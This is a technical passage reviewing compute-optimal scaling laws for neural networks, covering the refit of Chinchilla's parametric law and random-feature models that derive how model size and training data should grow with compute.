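Each study measured the optimum for its own training procedure and its own way of counting. Kaplan's exponent describes models trained with a long warmup and large batches, without counting the last layer's compute. It might be good advice for someone training under those conditions, but it failed as a guide for larger models because the conditions matter most at small scale. An error that fades as models grow changes the exponent, and extrapolation magnifies it, whereas an error that shifts N* by the same percentage at every budget changes the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters but not the exponent. The argument for a fixed ratio assumes that compute is proportional to ND and that developers tune every model size equally well, and neither assumption holds here.

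### The refit of the parametric law

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) checked the parametric fit without access to the original data. They recovered 245 runs from a published graph, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. They left out five runs with very few tokens per parameter and unusually high losses, and fitted the additive law to the remaining 240.

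Besiroglu's group found two errors in the original fit. Hoffmann's group had averaged the misfit over all the runs instead of summing it, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped before reaching the best constants. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this. The program also stopped early each time it refitted a random sample of the runs, so the estimates barely varied, which explains the narrow percentile range. According to Besiroglu's group, a range that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. The second error was rounding the data exponent to 0.28, when comments in the paper's source files give 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, this difference changes the data term by 13%.

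To find the recommended size for Gopher's budget, divide 5.76 × 10^23 by 6, which gives ND = 9.6 × 10^22. The closed formula is then

N* = G × (9.6 × 10^22)^(y/(x+y))

With the printed constants, G is 1.34 and the exponent is 0.452. With the refitted constants, G is 0.120 and the exponent is 0.513.

| | Printed | Original, unrounded | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
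| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| x (size) | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| y (data) | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Optimal parameters | 32 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Optimal tokens | 3.0 trillion | 2.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 93 | 59 | 18 |

The optimal model size from the refit is close to Chinchilla's actual size and agrees with the other two procedures. The refit also gives a loss exponent of 0.18 instead of 0.15, so halving the excess loss takes about 50 times as much compute instead of about 90.

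The refitted values of x and y differ by less than their standard errors of 0.02, which supports the premise that they are equal. But this result depends on which runs are included. When Besiroglu's group put the five excluded runs back, y rose to 0.45. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fitted 217 of the recovered runs, all below 10^21 FLOPs, and got an allocation exponent of 0.56 to 0.57. At Gopher's budget, its main set of constants gives an optimum of about 124 billion parameters and only six tokens per parameter.

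The flat minimum explains how such different recommendations can come from nearly the same data. According to Besiroglu's refitted law, a model of 40 billion or 124 billion parameters would have had an excess loss only about 2% above the best possible at Gopher's budget. At Gopher's actual size of 280 billion parameters, the excess loss would be 12% above the best possible. The data are therefore good enough to show that Gopher was too large, but not to determine the best size within a factor of two. The uncertainty grows with extrapolation, and for budgets of 10^26 FLOPs and above, Besiroglu and colleagues found that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter was consistent with their fit.

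### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer datasets have given best ratios below 20 tokens per parameter. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), an Apple study comparing ways of selecting web text for training, fits the additive law to 53 models on each of 11 datasets. The models had 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters and training budgets of 6 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs. The best ratio was typically 10 to 12, with no significant trend over this thousandfold range of compute, and was similar for all the selection methods.

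This is good evidence that the ratio is roughly constant within one experimental setup, but the constant varies between setups, so a ratio of 20 found in one may not be optimal in another. Porian's group found 14 to 16 tokens per parameter, while the largest Llama 3 model, which Meta describes as approximately compute-optimal, used about 39. These studies differ in data, architecture, tuning and scale, so the ratios alone are not enough to explain why they vary.

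Published exponents also vary, from 0.45 to 0.58 for transformers trained on web text in the list that Czech's group compiled, excluding Kaplan's. When compute grows a thousandfold, the best ratio of tokens to parameters doubles if the exponent is 0.45 and falls to a third if it is 0.58. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that Hoffmann's main findings held up under a range of deliberate changes to the analysis. This is reassuring about the original data, but it does not explain why the exponents differ between studies.

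Some of the spread may come from the parabolas in the IsoFLOP procedure. If x and y differ, the true curve is steeper on one side of its minimum, and the minimum of a fitted parabola slightly misses the true one. Czech and colleagues demonstrated this on noise-free data generated from Hoffmann's printed law. With sizes ranging from a sixteenth to sixteen times the optimum, the procedure gave a token count 5% too low at 10^24 FLOPs. When one exponent was three times the other, the shortfall was 23%. The allocation exponent was still correct, because the shift is the same percentage at every budget. The exponent becomes wrong if the experimenter centres the range of sizes away from the optimum by an amount that changes with the budget. Czech's group saw signs of this in the published curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek.

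They then applied both methods to the Llama 3 data. Extrapolated to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, the parabolas gave an optimal token count about 60% higher than the additive law did. If the additive law is right, following the parabolas would waste 6.5% of the budget, or about $1.4 million. After the group removed off-centre points and budgets where the curve had no clear minimum, the two methods nearly agreed. But the cost estimate depends on the additive law, which Videau and colleagues found can extrapolate badly. When they fitted it to an L-shaped selection of the Farseer runs, its error far beyond the fitted range was about 9.8%, compared with 1.6% for their modified law. When they fitted both laws to the full set, the errors were similar, at 2.5% for the additive law and 2.3% for the modified one.

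Fitting the whole law still has a statistical advantage. In simulations, the parabolas' estimates of the exponent had about eight times the variance of those from the full fit, even under conditions ideal for the parabolas. But changes in A and B barely affect the quality of the fit, so a fitting program can stop before it finds their best values. Czech's group avoid this by searching only over x and y and using ordinary linear regression to calculate the best E, A and B for each pair. This makes the search more reliable, but it cannot correct a law that has the wrong form.

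### Checking the allocation with whole training curves

All these procedures estimate the lowest point of a curve that is nearly flat there. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) describe a more sensitive check on how data should grow with model size in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*. They trained transformers of about 10 to 80 million parameters on images and chess game records, giving each model its estimated compute-optimal number of tokens. They then rescaled each loss curve by dividing the excess loss by its final value and the compute by the total for the run. The rescaled curves for all model sizes fell almost exactly on top of one another, which the group calls scaling collapse.

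The additive law explains why. Let S be the size term and T the data term at the end of a run, and let f be the fraction of the run completed. At that point the size term is already S, while the data term is f^(−y) × T, because the model has processed only a fraction f of its tokens. The excess loss divided by its final value is therefore

(S + f^(−y) × T)/(S + T) = 1 + (f^(−y) − 1) × T/(S + T)

Model size affects this expression only through T/(S + T), the data term's share of the final excess. By the balance condition, that share is x/(x+y) for every compute-optimal run, so all the curves coincide. For example, if both exponents are 0.3, every model's excess loss halfway through training is 12% above its final value. This derivation assumes a constant learning rate. With a decaying rate, the curves have a different shape, but in the experiments they matched even more closely. For much of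 the run, the curves differed less between model sizes than between runs of the same model with different random seeds.

If the number of tokens grows too fast with model size, the data term's share shrinks in larger models, and their rescaled curves lie below those of smaller ones. Qiu's group tested this on the chess data, where they had estimated that the optimal number of tokens grows as N^1.02 (an allocation exponent of 0.495). When they made tokens grow as N^1.2 instead, the final losses were only slightly worse, but the curves clearly separated. They suggest choosing the exponent that gives the best collapse, which would use data from entire runs instead of a few points near a minimum.

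The check cannot determine the ratio itself. If every model trains on twice its optimal number of tokens, the data term's share is still the same at every size, and the curves still collapse. The check also needs a good estimate of the irreducible loss, since subtracting the wrong value spoils the collapse. Poor tuning can also spoil it. In another experiment, Qiu's group used the same learning rate for all networks instead of adjusting it for width, and the curves separated even among small networks whose final losses were almost identical. Curves that fail to collapse may therefore indicate a wrong allocation, a badly scaled learning rate or both.

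## A random-feature model in which the optimum can be calculated

Experiments can find the best model size, but they can't explain why it is best or why its exponent has a particular value. Solvable models can explain both, because their loss can be derived from the properties of the data. We can then calculate the exponents x and y of the additive law, which Hoffmann's group had to fit, and change an assumption about the data to see whether the optimum moves.

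The random-feature model consists of a teacher, which produces the correct answers, and a student, which learns to reproduce them. The teacher's answer is a weighted sum of infinitely many features of the input, ordered by decreasing variance. The student receives only N numbers, each a fixed random combination of all the features, and its prediction is a weighted sum of them. Training changes only the N weights, so N is the model size. The loss is the average squared error.

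The random combinations represent the features that a network of limited width computes. A very wide network can learn while its internal features hardly change. When it does, it behaves like a linear model with one feature per parameter. The random-feature model describes this kind of training and leaves out feature learning.

### Students trained to convergence

In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) began with two real datasets, the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 and a set of Wikipedia articles converted into lists of numbers by a language model's embedding. They found the independent directions in which each dataset varies and sorted them by variance. From about the tenth direction onwards, the variances followed a power law over a few orders of magnitude, with no gap separating useful directions from noise. Learning one more direction therefore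 always helps, but a little less than learning the one before.

They gave their teacher's features the same structure, with the variance of the k-th feature proportional to k^(−b). The number b is the spectral decay exponent. They then found the student's best weights for D training examples exactly, with a penalty on large weights that they tuned for the lowest test loss. In simulations, the loss closely followed

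loss ∝ (1/N + 1/D)^(b−1)

The formula is symmetric in model size N and data D. If N equals D, doubling both lowers the loss by the same amount as making the model infinitely large while keeping the data fixed. Maloney and colleagues explain that each additional example reveals about one more feature, and the student needs one more parameter to represent it. They conclude that size and data should grow in equal proportion, as Hoffmann's group found for language models. The formula is a special case of the Skaling law, with x = y = 1 and k = b − 1.

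The power law holds only while the teacher has more features than the student has parameters or training examples. In simulations without label noise, where the teacher had 1,000 features and the student had more than 1,000 parameters, the loss dropped abruptly to zero when the dataset reached 1,000 examples.

Maloney's group point out that solving for the best weights exactly is equivalent to training for an unlimited time. Their result therefore shows how to balance parameters against data when training compute is unlimited, but not how to divide a fixed compute budget.

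### How many features a student learns

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, kept the same kind of teacher and student but followed the loss throughout training. They also let the target vary in difficulty. A target is easy if it depends mainly on the features with the largest variance, and hard if much of it depends on features far down the list. Two exponents describe the data and the target:

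variance of the k-th feature ∝ k^(−b)

contribution of the k-th feature to the target's variance ∝ k^(−(1+bs))

The spectral decay exponent b is greater than 1, so the variances have a finite sum. The source exponent s is larger for easier targets. In Bordelon and colleagues' notation, s = (a − 1)/b. In *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, the 2024 paper with the 10^7-operation example, b = 2α and s = (2α + 2β − 1)/(2α). In Maloney's target, every feature has the same typical weight, so s = (b − 1)/b.

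Bordelon's group used b = 1.25 and s = 0.4 in many of its simulations. With these values, the kth feature's contribution to the target's variance falls as k^(−1.5), so the first 100 features account for about 92% of it.

Suppose first that the student has unlimited size, so that only training time limits it. Gradient descent then acts on each feature separately. The slope of the loss with respect to a feature's weight is proportional to the feature's variance times the remaining error in the weight. Every update therefore removes a fraction of the error proportional to k^(−b), and after t updates, in suitable units, the fraction left is

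e^(−t × k^(−b))

This fraction stays close to 1 until t reaches about k^b, and then quickly falls towards zero. With b = 1.25, the 100th feature takes about 316 times as long to learn as the first, and the 10,000th takes 100,000 times as long. After t steps, the student has learned about t^(1/b) features and very little of the rest.

The excess loss is the part of the target that depends on unlearned features. Adding up the contributions k^(−(1+bs)) of all the features after the K-th gives a total proportional to K^(−bs). With K = t^(1/b), this becomes

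excess loss ∝ t^(−s)

Now suppose that training time is unlimited and the student has only N weights. Bordelon's group calculated what fraction of the k-th feature's weight the student fails to learn, on average over the random combinations:

1/(1 + (K/k)^b), where K is proportional to N

The cutoff is gradual. With b = 1.25, the student learns 95% of the weight of feature K/10, half that of feature K and 5% that of feature 10K. A student of size N therefore captures a number of features roughly proportional to N, and its excess loss levels off at a value proportional to N^(−bs). *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) supports this by proving that, for s up to 1, training on N random combinations is almost certain to give much the same result as training on the N features with the largest variance.

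The floor behaves differently for very easy targets, because small errors in the first few features outweigh everything the student has not learned. Bordelon's group put the change at s = 2, but the theorem covers only values of s up to 1, and the formulas below assume s < 1.

Bordelon's group calculated the whole training curve using dynamical mean-field theory. This method from statistical physics replaces the details of one random system with averages that become exact as the system grows. Their simulations matched the calculated curves. Early in training, the gap between a finite student and an unlimited one shrank as 1/N for every target; later it shrank more slowly, as N^(−bs). The student has learned few features at the early stage, so its size does not yet limit it much.

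### The optimal allocation

To find the optimum, Bordelon's group approximated the excess loss by the sum of the two limits, leaving out constant factors:

excess loss = N^(−bs) + t^(−s)

With a fixed batch size, compute is proportional to Nt. This is the additive law with x = bs and y = s, so the general solution gives

N* ∝ C^(1/(1+b))

t* ∝ C^(b/(1+b))

excess loss ∝ C^(−bs/(1+b))

A shorter argument gives the same result. A student of size N can represent about N features and takes about N^b steps to learn them. If training stops much sooner, some of its parameters are wasted, and if it continues much longer, the student has little left to learn. The best training time is therefore about N^b steps, which makes the compute about N^(1+b).

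The source exponent s affects how fast the loss falls, but not how compute is best divided between model size and training time. Both affect the loss by determining how many features are learned, so the best balance between them doesn't depend on how much each feature matters to the target.

With b = 1.25 and s = 0.4, the optimal model size grows as C^0.44, training steps grow as C^0.56, and excess loss falls as C^(−0.22). With a thousand times more compute, the optimal model is 22 times larger and trains for 46 times as many steps, so the number of steps per parameter roughly doubles. The excess loss falls by a factor of 4.6.

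The table shows how the allocation changes with b. The product bs is 0.5 in every row, so the loss of a fully trained student falls with N at the same rate throughout.

| b | s | Size exponent | Steps exponent | Loss exponent | Growth in steps per parameter for 1,000 times more compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | none |
| 1.25 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 2.2 times |
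| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 4 times |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 10 times |

If the variances fall quickly, later features take much longer to learn, so more of any added compute must go into training steps. Bordelon's group simulated students with 32 to 1,024 parameters for different values of b, and the lowest loss at each compute budget followed the predicted power laws.

These results seem to conflict with Maloney's conclusion that model size and data should grow together, but the two differ in how thoroughly the student uses its data. Bordelon's group also analysed training to convergence on a fixed dataset and found that the student then learns about D features from D examples, just as it can represent about N features with N parameters. In one-pass training with one example per update, D examples allow only D updates, and the student learns about D^(1/b) features. With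 b = 1.25, it learns roughly 63,000 features from one pass through a million examples, compared with on the order of a million after full training. Learning the extra features takes many more updates, and a fixed compute budget limits how many the student can make.

Applying the formula to a real network requires the value of b for the features the network trains on, which may differ from the value for the raw data. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, proved that passing Gaussian data through a random layer with a polynomial activation function leaves b unchanged apart from logarithmic corrections. These corrections are large enough to matter in practice, since a single layer lowered the fitted exponent by 0.14 to 0.25 in their calculations for data with b = 1.31. For CIFAR-10 images, which have an exponent of 1.35, they found values between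 1.13 and 1.34 in the layers of an untrained image network, and up to 1.53 in the last layers of trained ones. As b rises from 1.13 to 1.53, the size exponent 1/(1+b) falls from 0.47 to 0.40.

### Why one large student beats many small ones

A computing budget could also be used to train an ensemble, a group of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. With E students of size N, the compute is N × E × t. Each student has its own random combinations, so averaging cancels some of their individual errors.

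The loss of an ensemble has two parts. The bias is the error that would remain after averaging over infinitely many students, and the variance comes from the differences between individual students. For unlimited data, Bordelon's group write the excess loss as

bias(N, t) + V(N, t)/(N × E)

where V measures the variance. At a fixed budget and training time, N × E is fixed, so the divisor is the same for one large student as for many small ones. As long as both the bias and V fall or stay level when N increases, the best choice is therefore E = 1.

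Because of the bias, even an infinite ensemble of small students cannot match a large one. Students of size N leave, on average, the same fraction of feature k unlearned, and averaging their predictions preserves that fraction, so reducing it requires a larger N.

*No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) proves a similar result for students trained to convergence on a finite dataset. If the total number of random features is fixed and the penalty on large weights is tuned, a single student that uses all the features has the lowest achievable test error, but its advantage can be very small. When models have more parameters than training examples, the dataset limits what they can learn, and *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) finds that an ensemble then performs about as well as a single model with the same total number of parameters.

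### A test on image networks

Bordelon's group tested their formula on residual networks, a standard design for image recognition, trained to tell animate from inanimate objects in CIFAR-5M, a large collection of small images. They first linearised each network, replacing it with its linear approximation around its initial parameters. The features of a linearised network are the derivatives of the original network's output with respect to each parameter, and they stay fixed during training.

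Measurements on the initial networks gave b = 2.0. The share of the target left unexplained by the first k features fell as k^(−0.15), which gives bs = 0.15 and s = 0.075. The predicted loss exponent is therefore 0.15/(1 + 2.0) = 0.05, and the losses of the linearised networks agreed closely with it. This is stronger evidence than a good fit, because both exponents were measured before training. The comparison tested how fast the best loss falls, but it did not test whether the best model size grows as C^(1/3), as the same exponents imply.

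With a loss exponent of 0.05, halving the excess loss would take about a million times as much compute. Ordinary networks of the same design, which could change their features, improved much faster. After training, b had fallen from 2.0 to about 1.4, and a single direction in the new features explained a growing share of the target. Bordelon's group then recalculated the prediction from the trained features, but the actual loss still fell faster than predicted. The features had kept changing during training, so no single pair of values for b and s described the whole run. The random-feature model is accurate for networks with fixed features, but its exponents do not apply to networks that learn their features.

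### Label noise and the additive law

Bordelon's group worked out each limit with the other resource unlimited, added the two, and assumed a learning rate small enough, or batches large enough, to make SGD noise negligible. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, proved a similar law with both model size and data finite and with random noise in the labels. They train the student on one example per update and use each example once. The learning rate halves at regular intervals, about every 50,000 examples in a run of a million.

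For Gaussian data and targets with s = (b − 1)/b, the same difficulty as Maloney's, they proved that the excess loss lies within constant factors of

N^(−(b−1)) + (D/log D)^(−(b−1)/b)

The upper and lower bounds have the same form and hold with high probability over the random combinations. Apart from the logarithm, they contain the same two terms that Bordelon's group added together, so the optimal model size again grows as C^(1/(1+b)). In simulations with b = 1.5, Lin and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.54 for the size term and 0.34 for the data term, compared with 0.50 and 0.33 in theory. With b = 2, they fitted 1.07 and 0.49, compared with 1.00 and 0.50.

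The theorem bears on the first premise of the argument for a fixed ratio, that the data term does not depend on N. Classical statistics suggests that it should, because a model with more parameters has more ways to fit the noise in its labels. Bottou and Bousquet's simplest bound has this property. Lin's group calculated the error due to noise and found it proportional to

min(N, D^(1/b))/D

Noise adds an error of about 1/D to each feature the student learns. In one pass, SGD learns at most about D^(1/b) features, however many parameters the student has, so the total error from noise is at most about D^(1/b)/D = D^(−(b−1)/b). This bound shrinks at the same rate as the data term, so noise can change the constants in the law but not its exponents.

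This is partly because the falling learning rate limits the effect of noise in the latest examples. Lin's group obtained the same law with a constant learning rate by averaging the weights over the run instead of using the final ones.

For easier targets, where s is greater than 1 − 1/b, the student learns the important features early. Learning the unimportant ones after that adds more error from noise than it removes. The example with b = 1.25 and s = 0.4 belongs to this group, because 1 − 1/b is 0.2. If we ignore logarithms and constant factors, a student that sees a million examples with a noise variance of 1 learns about 63,000 features. This leaves an error of 0.004 from unlearned features but adds 0.063 from noise. If the initial learning rate is a tenth as large, the student learns only 10,000 features. The two errors are then 0.01 each, and the total falls from 0.067 to 0.02.

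With the learning rate tuned in this way, the theorem of Lin's group gives a different optimum for targets with s between 1 − 1/b and 1:

N* ∝ C^(1/(2+bs))

D* ∝ C^((1+bs)/(2+bs))

excess loss ∝ C^(−bs/(2+bs))

With noise, model size in the example grows as C^0.40 instead of C^0.44, and data as C^0.60 instead of C^0.56. Under the same simplified assumptions, the best use of a budget of 10^10 is 10,000 parameters and a million examples, compared with about 28,000 parameters and 360,000 examples without noise. The difficulty of the target now affects the allocation because it determines how many features are worth learning from noisy data. *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (2026) derives the same exponents for both kinds of target when the learning rate schedule is optimal.

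### Equal exponents as a special case

The second premise of the argument for a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters is that the size and data exponents are equal. In the random-feature model with one-pass training and no label noise, these exponents are bs and s, which are equal only if b = 1. The model requires b > 1, so the exponents can approach equality but never reach it. The best ratio of data to parameters therefore rises with compute as C^((b−1)/(b+1)).

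This rise is slow when b is close to 1. With b = 1.1, a thousand times more compute raises the best ratio by only 39%, which would be hard to detect near a flat minimum, so the model is compatible with experiments in which the ratio looks constant. Bordelon's group cites Hoffmann's finding that data should grow slightly faster than model size as support for the theory. That support weakened when Besiroglu's refit raised the model-size exponent from the parametric fit from 0.46 to 0.51. A true exponent above one half would require b to be less than 1, but then the variances have no finite sum and the derivation fails.

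Other assumptions about the features can change whether the exponents are equal. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (2026) analyses a similar model in which the features are sparse, meaning only a few are active for any one input. This model has one regime in which size and data share an exponent and another in which their exponents differ.

Label noise makes equal growth harder to achieve. According to the results of Lin's group, the size exponent is the smaller of 1/(1+b) and 1/(2+bs). It can approach one half only if b approaches 1 and bs approaches 0, and the loss exponent then also approaches 0. The group studied a case on this boundary, in which the variances fall as 1/k times a power of a logarithm, and found that the loss improves only as a power of the logarithm of N and D.

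The same formulas limit which pairs of exponents can occur together. If the loss exponent is 0.18, as in Besiroglu's refit for language models, the size exponent can be at most (1 − 0.18)/2 = 0.41. Published estimates for transformers trained on web text are 0.45 or higher. A linear student trained by SGD on noisy labels therefore cannot reproduce both measurements, even though it reproduces the additive form of the law.

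## How the optimum changes with the data and the target

Bordelon and colleagues found the optimum of the random-feature model by adding two limits on the loss, one from model size and one from training time. Their formula assumes a hard target (s below 1), variances with a finite sum (b above 1) and negligible SGD noise. In *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, Paquette and colleagues keep the same teacher and student but drop all three assumptions. Their labels contain no noise, and the learning rate stays constant during each run. They find seven regimes, which they call phases, and the earlier formula for the optimum holds in only one of them.

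### How SGD leads to an equation for the loss

Regrouping the student's N weights gives N directions in which gradient descent acts independently. Let λ be the variance of the student's inputs along one direction, and let e be the average squared error of the weight there. With learning rate η and one example per update, an update replaces e with

(1 − 2ηλ + 2η²λ²) × e + η²λ × L

where L is the current loss. The first part is slightly smaller than e, because gradient descent removes a little of the error. The second part is new error. A single example gives only a rough estimate of the slope, and the estimate is rougher when the student's predictions are worse, so the added error is proportional to the loss.

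Weighting each direction's error by its variance and adding up the results gives the loss after t updates:

L(t) = F(t) + K(t−1) × L(0) + K(t−2) × L(1) + … + K(0) × L(t−1)

F(t) is the loss that gradient descent would leave without noise. K(m) is the extra loss that remains m updates after SGD adds noise at a loss of 1. This is a Volterra equation, meaning that the current loss depends on all past losses.

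Noise raises the loss, and a higher loss creates more noise, so training is stable only if the values of K add up to less than 1. Their sum is roughly half the learning rate times the sum of the variances of the data's features. When b is above 1, that sum is finite, and one learning rate works for every model size. Paquette's group prove that repeated rounds of noise change the loss only by a constant factor if the learning rate is at most half the largest stable one. The loss then stays within constant factors of F(t) + K(t)/η. Batch size doesn't affect the exponents, because progress in a stable run depends on how many examples are processed, not on how they are grouped.

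### Four sources of loss

For b above 1, F contributes three terms to the loss and K contributes one. Without constant factors, the sum is

t^(−s) + N^(−b × min(1, s)) + N^(−1) × t^(−(1−1/b)) + t^(−(2−1/b))

The term t^(−s) comes from aligned features, which are directions in the student that nearly coincide with the leading features of the data. Gradient descent learns them in order of variance, as it would in a student of unlimited size.

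The term N^(−b × min(1, s)) is the capacity limit. It measures the part of the target that no weighted sum of the student's N inputs can reproduce, so further training does not reduce it.

The third term, N^(−1) × t^(−(1−1/b)), comes from distorted features and matters only when s is above 1. The random combinations scatter about 1/N of each leading feature across many of the student's low-variance directions, where gradient descent can recover it only slowly. With b = 2, the term falls as the inverse square root of training time, so a tenfold reduction takes 100 times as many updates. This is the 1/N gap that Bordelon's group found early in training.

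The last term, t^(−(2−1/b)), is SGD noise. Much of it enters during the first updates, when the loss is large. The noise adds error to each direction in proportion to its variance, so the error in the k-th direction adds about k^(−2b) to the loss. After t updates, gradient descent has removed the noise from about the first t^(1/b) directions. Summing k^(−2b) over the remaining directions gives t^(−(2−1/b)).

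This noise comes from the random choice of examples and fades as the loss falls, whereas noise in the labels would persist. According to Paquette's group, label noise leaves the exponents unchanged until it becomes the main limit, after which more compute brings no benefit. Lin's group avoided such a limit by lowering the learning rate during training.

The first premise of the argument for a fixed ratio is that the excess loss is the sum of one size term and one data term. Here, that holds for hard targets, because the distorted-feature term is absent and the noise term is smaller than the aligned one. It fails for easier targets, where one term depends on both N and t, and the excess loss can't be written as an increasing function of an additive law.

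Some evidence suggests that the two-term additive law is too simple for language models as well. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that it fits the recovered Chinchilla runs worse than two flexible regression methods do. More flexible methods should fit better, but the paper also concludes that the size exponent is better treated as varying with N. This is not evidence for distorted features in particular. Videau's group found that extra parameters help more when there are more tokens, whereas longer training shrinks the distorted-feature term and leaves less for extra parameters to remove.

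### Where the terms cross

At a fixed budget, t = C/N, so each term becomes a power of N that either rises or falls as the model grows. The table gives the four terms for b = 2.

| Term | Value at fixed compute, b = 2 | As the model grows |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned features | (N/C)^s | Rises, because there are fewer updates |
| Capacity | N^(−2s) if s is below 1, otherwise N^(−2) | Falls |
| Distorted features | N^(−1/2) × C^(−1/2) | Falls |
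| SGD noise | (N/C)^1.5 | Rises, because there are fewer updates |

The sum of four positive terms is at most four times the largest, so the largest term determines the exponents. The best model size is therefore where the largest term that decreases with model size equals the largest term that increases with it, up to a constant factor. Moving away from this size in either direction makes one of these two terms larger.

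Take a hard target with s = 0.75. The aligned and capacity terms cross where (N/C)^0.75 = N^(−1.5), which gives

N* ∝ C^(1/3), excess loss ∝ C^(−0.5)

The number of updates is then C^(2/3), or N², so the best strategy is to train each model to its limit, as in the two-limit formula.

For an easy target with s = 1.25, the distorted features take over from the aligned ones before the student reaches its capacity. These two terms cross where (N/C)^1.25 = N^(−1/2) × C^(−1/2), which gives

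N* ∝ C^0.43, excess loss ∝ C^(−0.71)

The exact exponents are 3/7 and 5/7. Training beyond this crossing still lowers the loss of a given model, but a larger model is a better use of the compute. As long as distorted features are the main source of loss, doubling the model's size and halving the number of updates lowers the loss by 29%.

With a very easy target, such as s = 2, gradient descent learns the aligned features so quickly that the SGD noise outlasts them. Noise and distorted features cross where (N/C)^1.5 = N^(−1/2) × C^(−1/2), which gives

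N* ∝ C^(1/2), excess loss ∝ C^(−0.75)

Setting all constant factors to 1 shows how early training should stop. The table uses a budget of 10^12.

| Target | Best model size | Updates | Updates needed to reach the capacity limit | Loss at the optimum | Capacity limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (s = 0.75) | 10,000 | 100 million | 100 million | 10^(−6) | 10^(−6) |
| Easy (s = 1.25) | 139,000 | 7.2 million | 19 billion | 2.7 × 10^(−9) | 5.2 × 10^(−11) |
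| Very easy (s = 2) | 1 million | 1 million | 1 trillion | 10^(−9) | 10^(−12) |

For the easy target, the best run takes about 1/2,700 of the time needed to reach the capacity limit and ends with a loss about 50 times that limit. Paquette's group prove that for every b above 1, training through the stretch in which distorted features are the main source of loss is never compute-optimal.

The target's difficulty therefore affects the allocation even without label noise, but only in the middle range. For hard targets, the size exponent is 1/(1+b) regardless of s. Between s = 1 and s = 2 − 1/b, it rises from 1/(1+b) to 1/2. Above that range, making the target easier changes neither the allocation exponent nor the loss exponent, because the two terms that matter at the optimum do not depend on s.

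*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) lists the same four terms for a student with fixed features, but gives the capacity term as N^(−b × min(2, s)). The two versions differ only when s is above 1. The formula from Paquette's group multiplies each feature's contribution to the target by the average fraction of it that the student fails to learn. Squaring that fraction gives the min(2, s) exponent, but leaves out the differences between students with different random combinations, which contribute about N^(−b).

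The disagreement does not affect the optimum, because both versions make the capacity term negligible there. In the example with s = 1.25, the capacity term falls as C^(−0.86) or C^(−1.07), while the loss falls only as C^(−0.71). The disagreement would matter if an easy-target model were trained until its loss stopped falling, since the two formulas predict different final losses.

### When the variances fall slowly

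If b is below 1, the variances have no finite sum, and the two-limit calculation no longer works. Paquette's group instead give the data a finite number of features, larger than N but proportional to it. The sum of the variances then grows as N^(1−b), so the learning rate has to shrink as N^(−(1−b)) to keep training stable. With b = 0.8, for example, a model ten times larger needs a learning rate about 37% lower.

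Larger models therefore make less progress per update, which changes two of the terms:

aligned features = (t × N^(−(1−b)))^(−s)

SGD noise = N^(2−1/b−b) × t^(−(2−1/b))

The capacity term stays the same, and the distorted-feature term becomes too small to matter.

For hard targets, the optimum is again to train the model to its capacity limit. This would take N^b updates at a fixed learning rate, but the lower learning rate multiplies the number of updates by N^(1−b), bringing the total to N. Model size and training time therefore both grow as C^(1/2).

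For easier targets, the loss from noise can last longer than the loss from the aligned features. The best allocation then depends on how the noise changes with model size at fixed compute. A larger model has fewer updates to remove noise, but its lower learning rate also adds less noise. With t = C/N, the noise term is proportional to N^(4−2/b−b). The exponent is zero at b = 2 − √2, or about 0.586.

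When b is between 0.586 and 1, noise increases with model size at a fixed budget. The optimum is where noise equals the capacity limit, so the optimal model size again scales as C^(1/2). When b is between 0.5 and 0.586, noise decreases with model size, so enlarging the model helps until the loss from unlearned aligned features is as large as the noise. With b = 0.55, the size exponent is 0.56 for s = 1.5 and 0.62 for s = 3, so the optimal number of updates per parameter falls as compute grows.

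When b is exactly 0.586, the noise term depends only on the product of N and t, so the IsoFLOP curve has a flat stretch where all model sizes are equally good up to constant factors. The loss exponent is the same on both sides of this boundary, but the size exponent jumps, from 0.50 to 0.57 when s = 1.5.

The table lists all seven phases, with the formulas rewritten in terms of b and s. In phase IVb, M stands for 2(1 + bs − 2b) − b²(s − 1).

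| Phase | Range | Terms that cross at the optimum | Size exponent | Loss exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | b > 1, 0 < s < 1 | Aligned features and capacity | 1/(1+b) | bs/(1+b) |
| II | b > 1, 1 < s < 2 − 1/b | Aligned and distorted features | (1+bs−b)/(1+bs) | bs/(1+bs) |
| III | b > 1, s > 2 − 1/b | SGD noise and distorted features | 1/2 | 1 − 1/(2b) |
| IVa | 0.586 < b < 1, s > 1 | SGD noise and capacity | 1/2 | b/2 |
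| IVb | 0.5 < b < 0.586, s > 1 | SGD noise and aligned features | (1+bs−2b)/M | bs(1−b)/M |
| Ib | b < 1, 0 < s < 1 | Aligned features and capacity | 1/2 | bs/2 |
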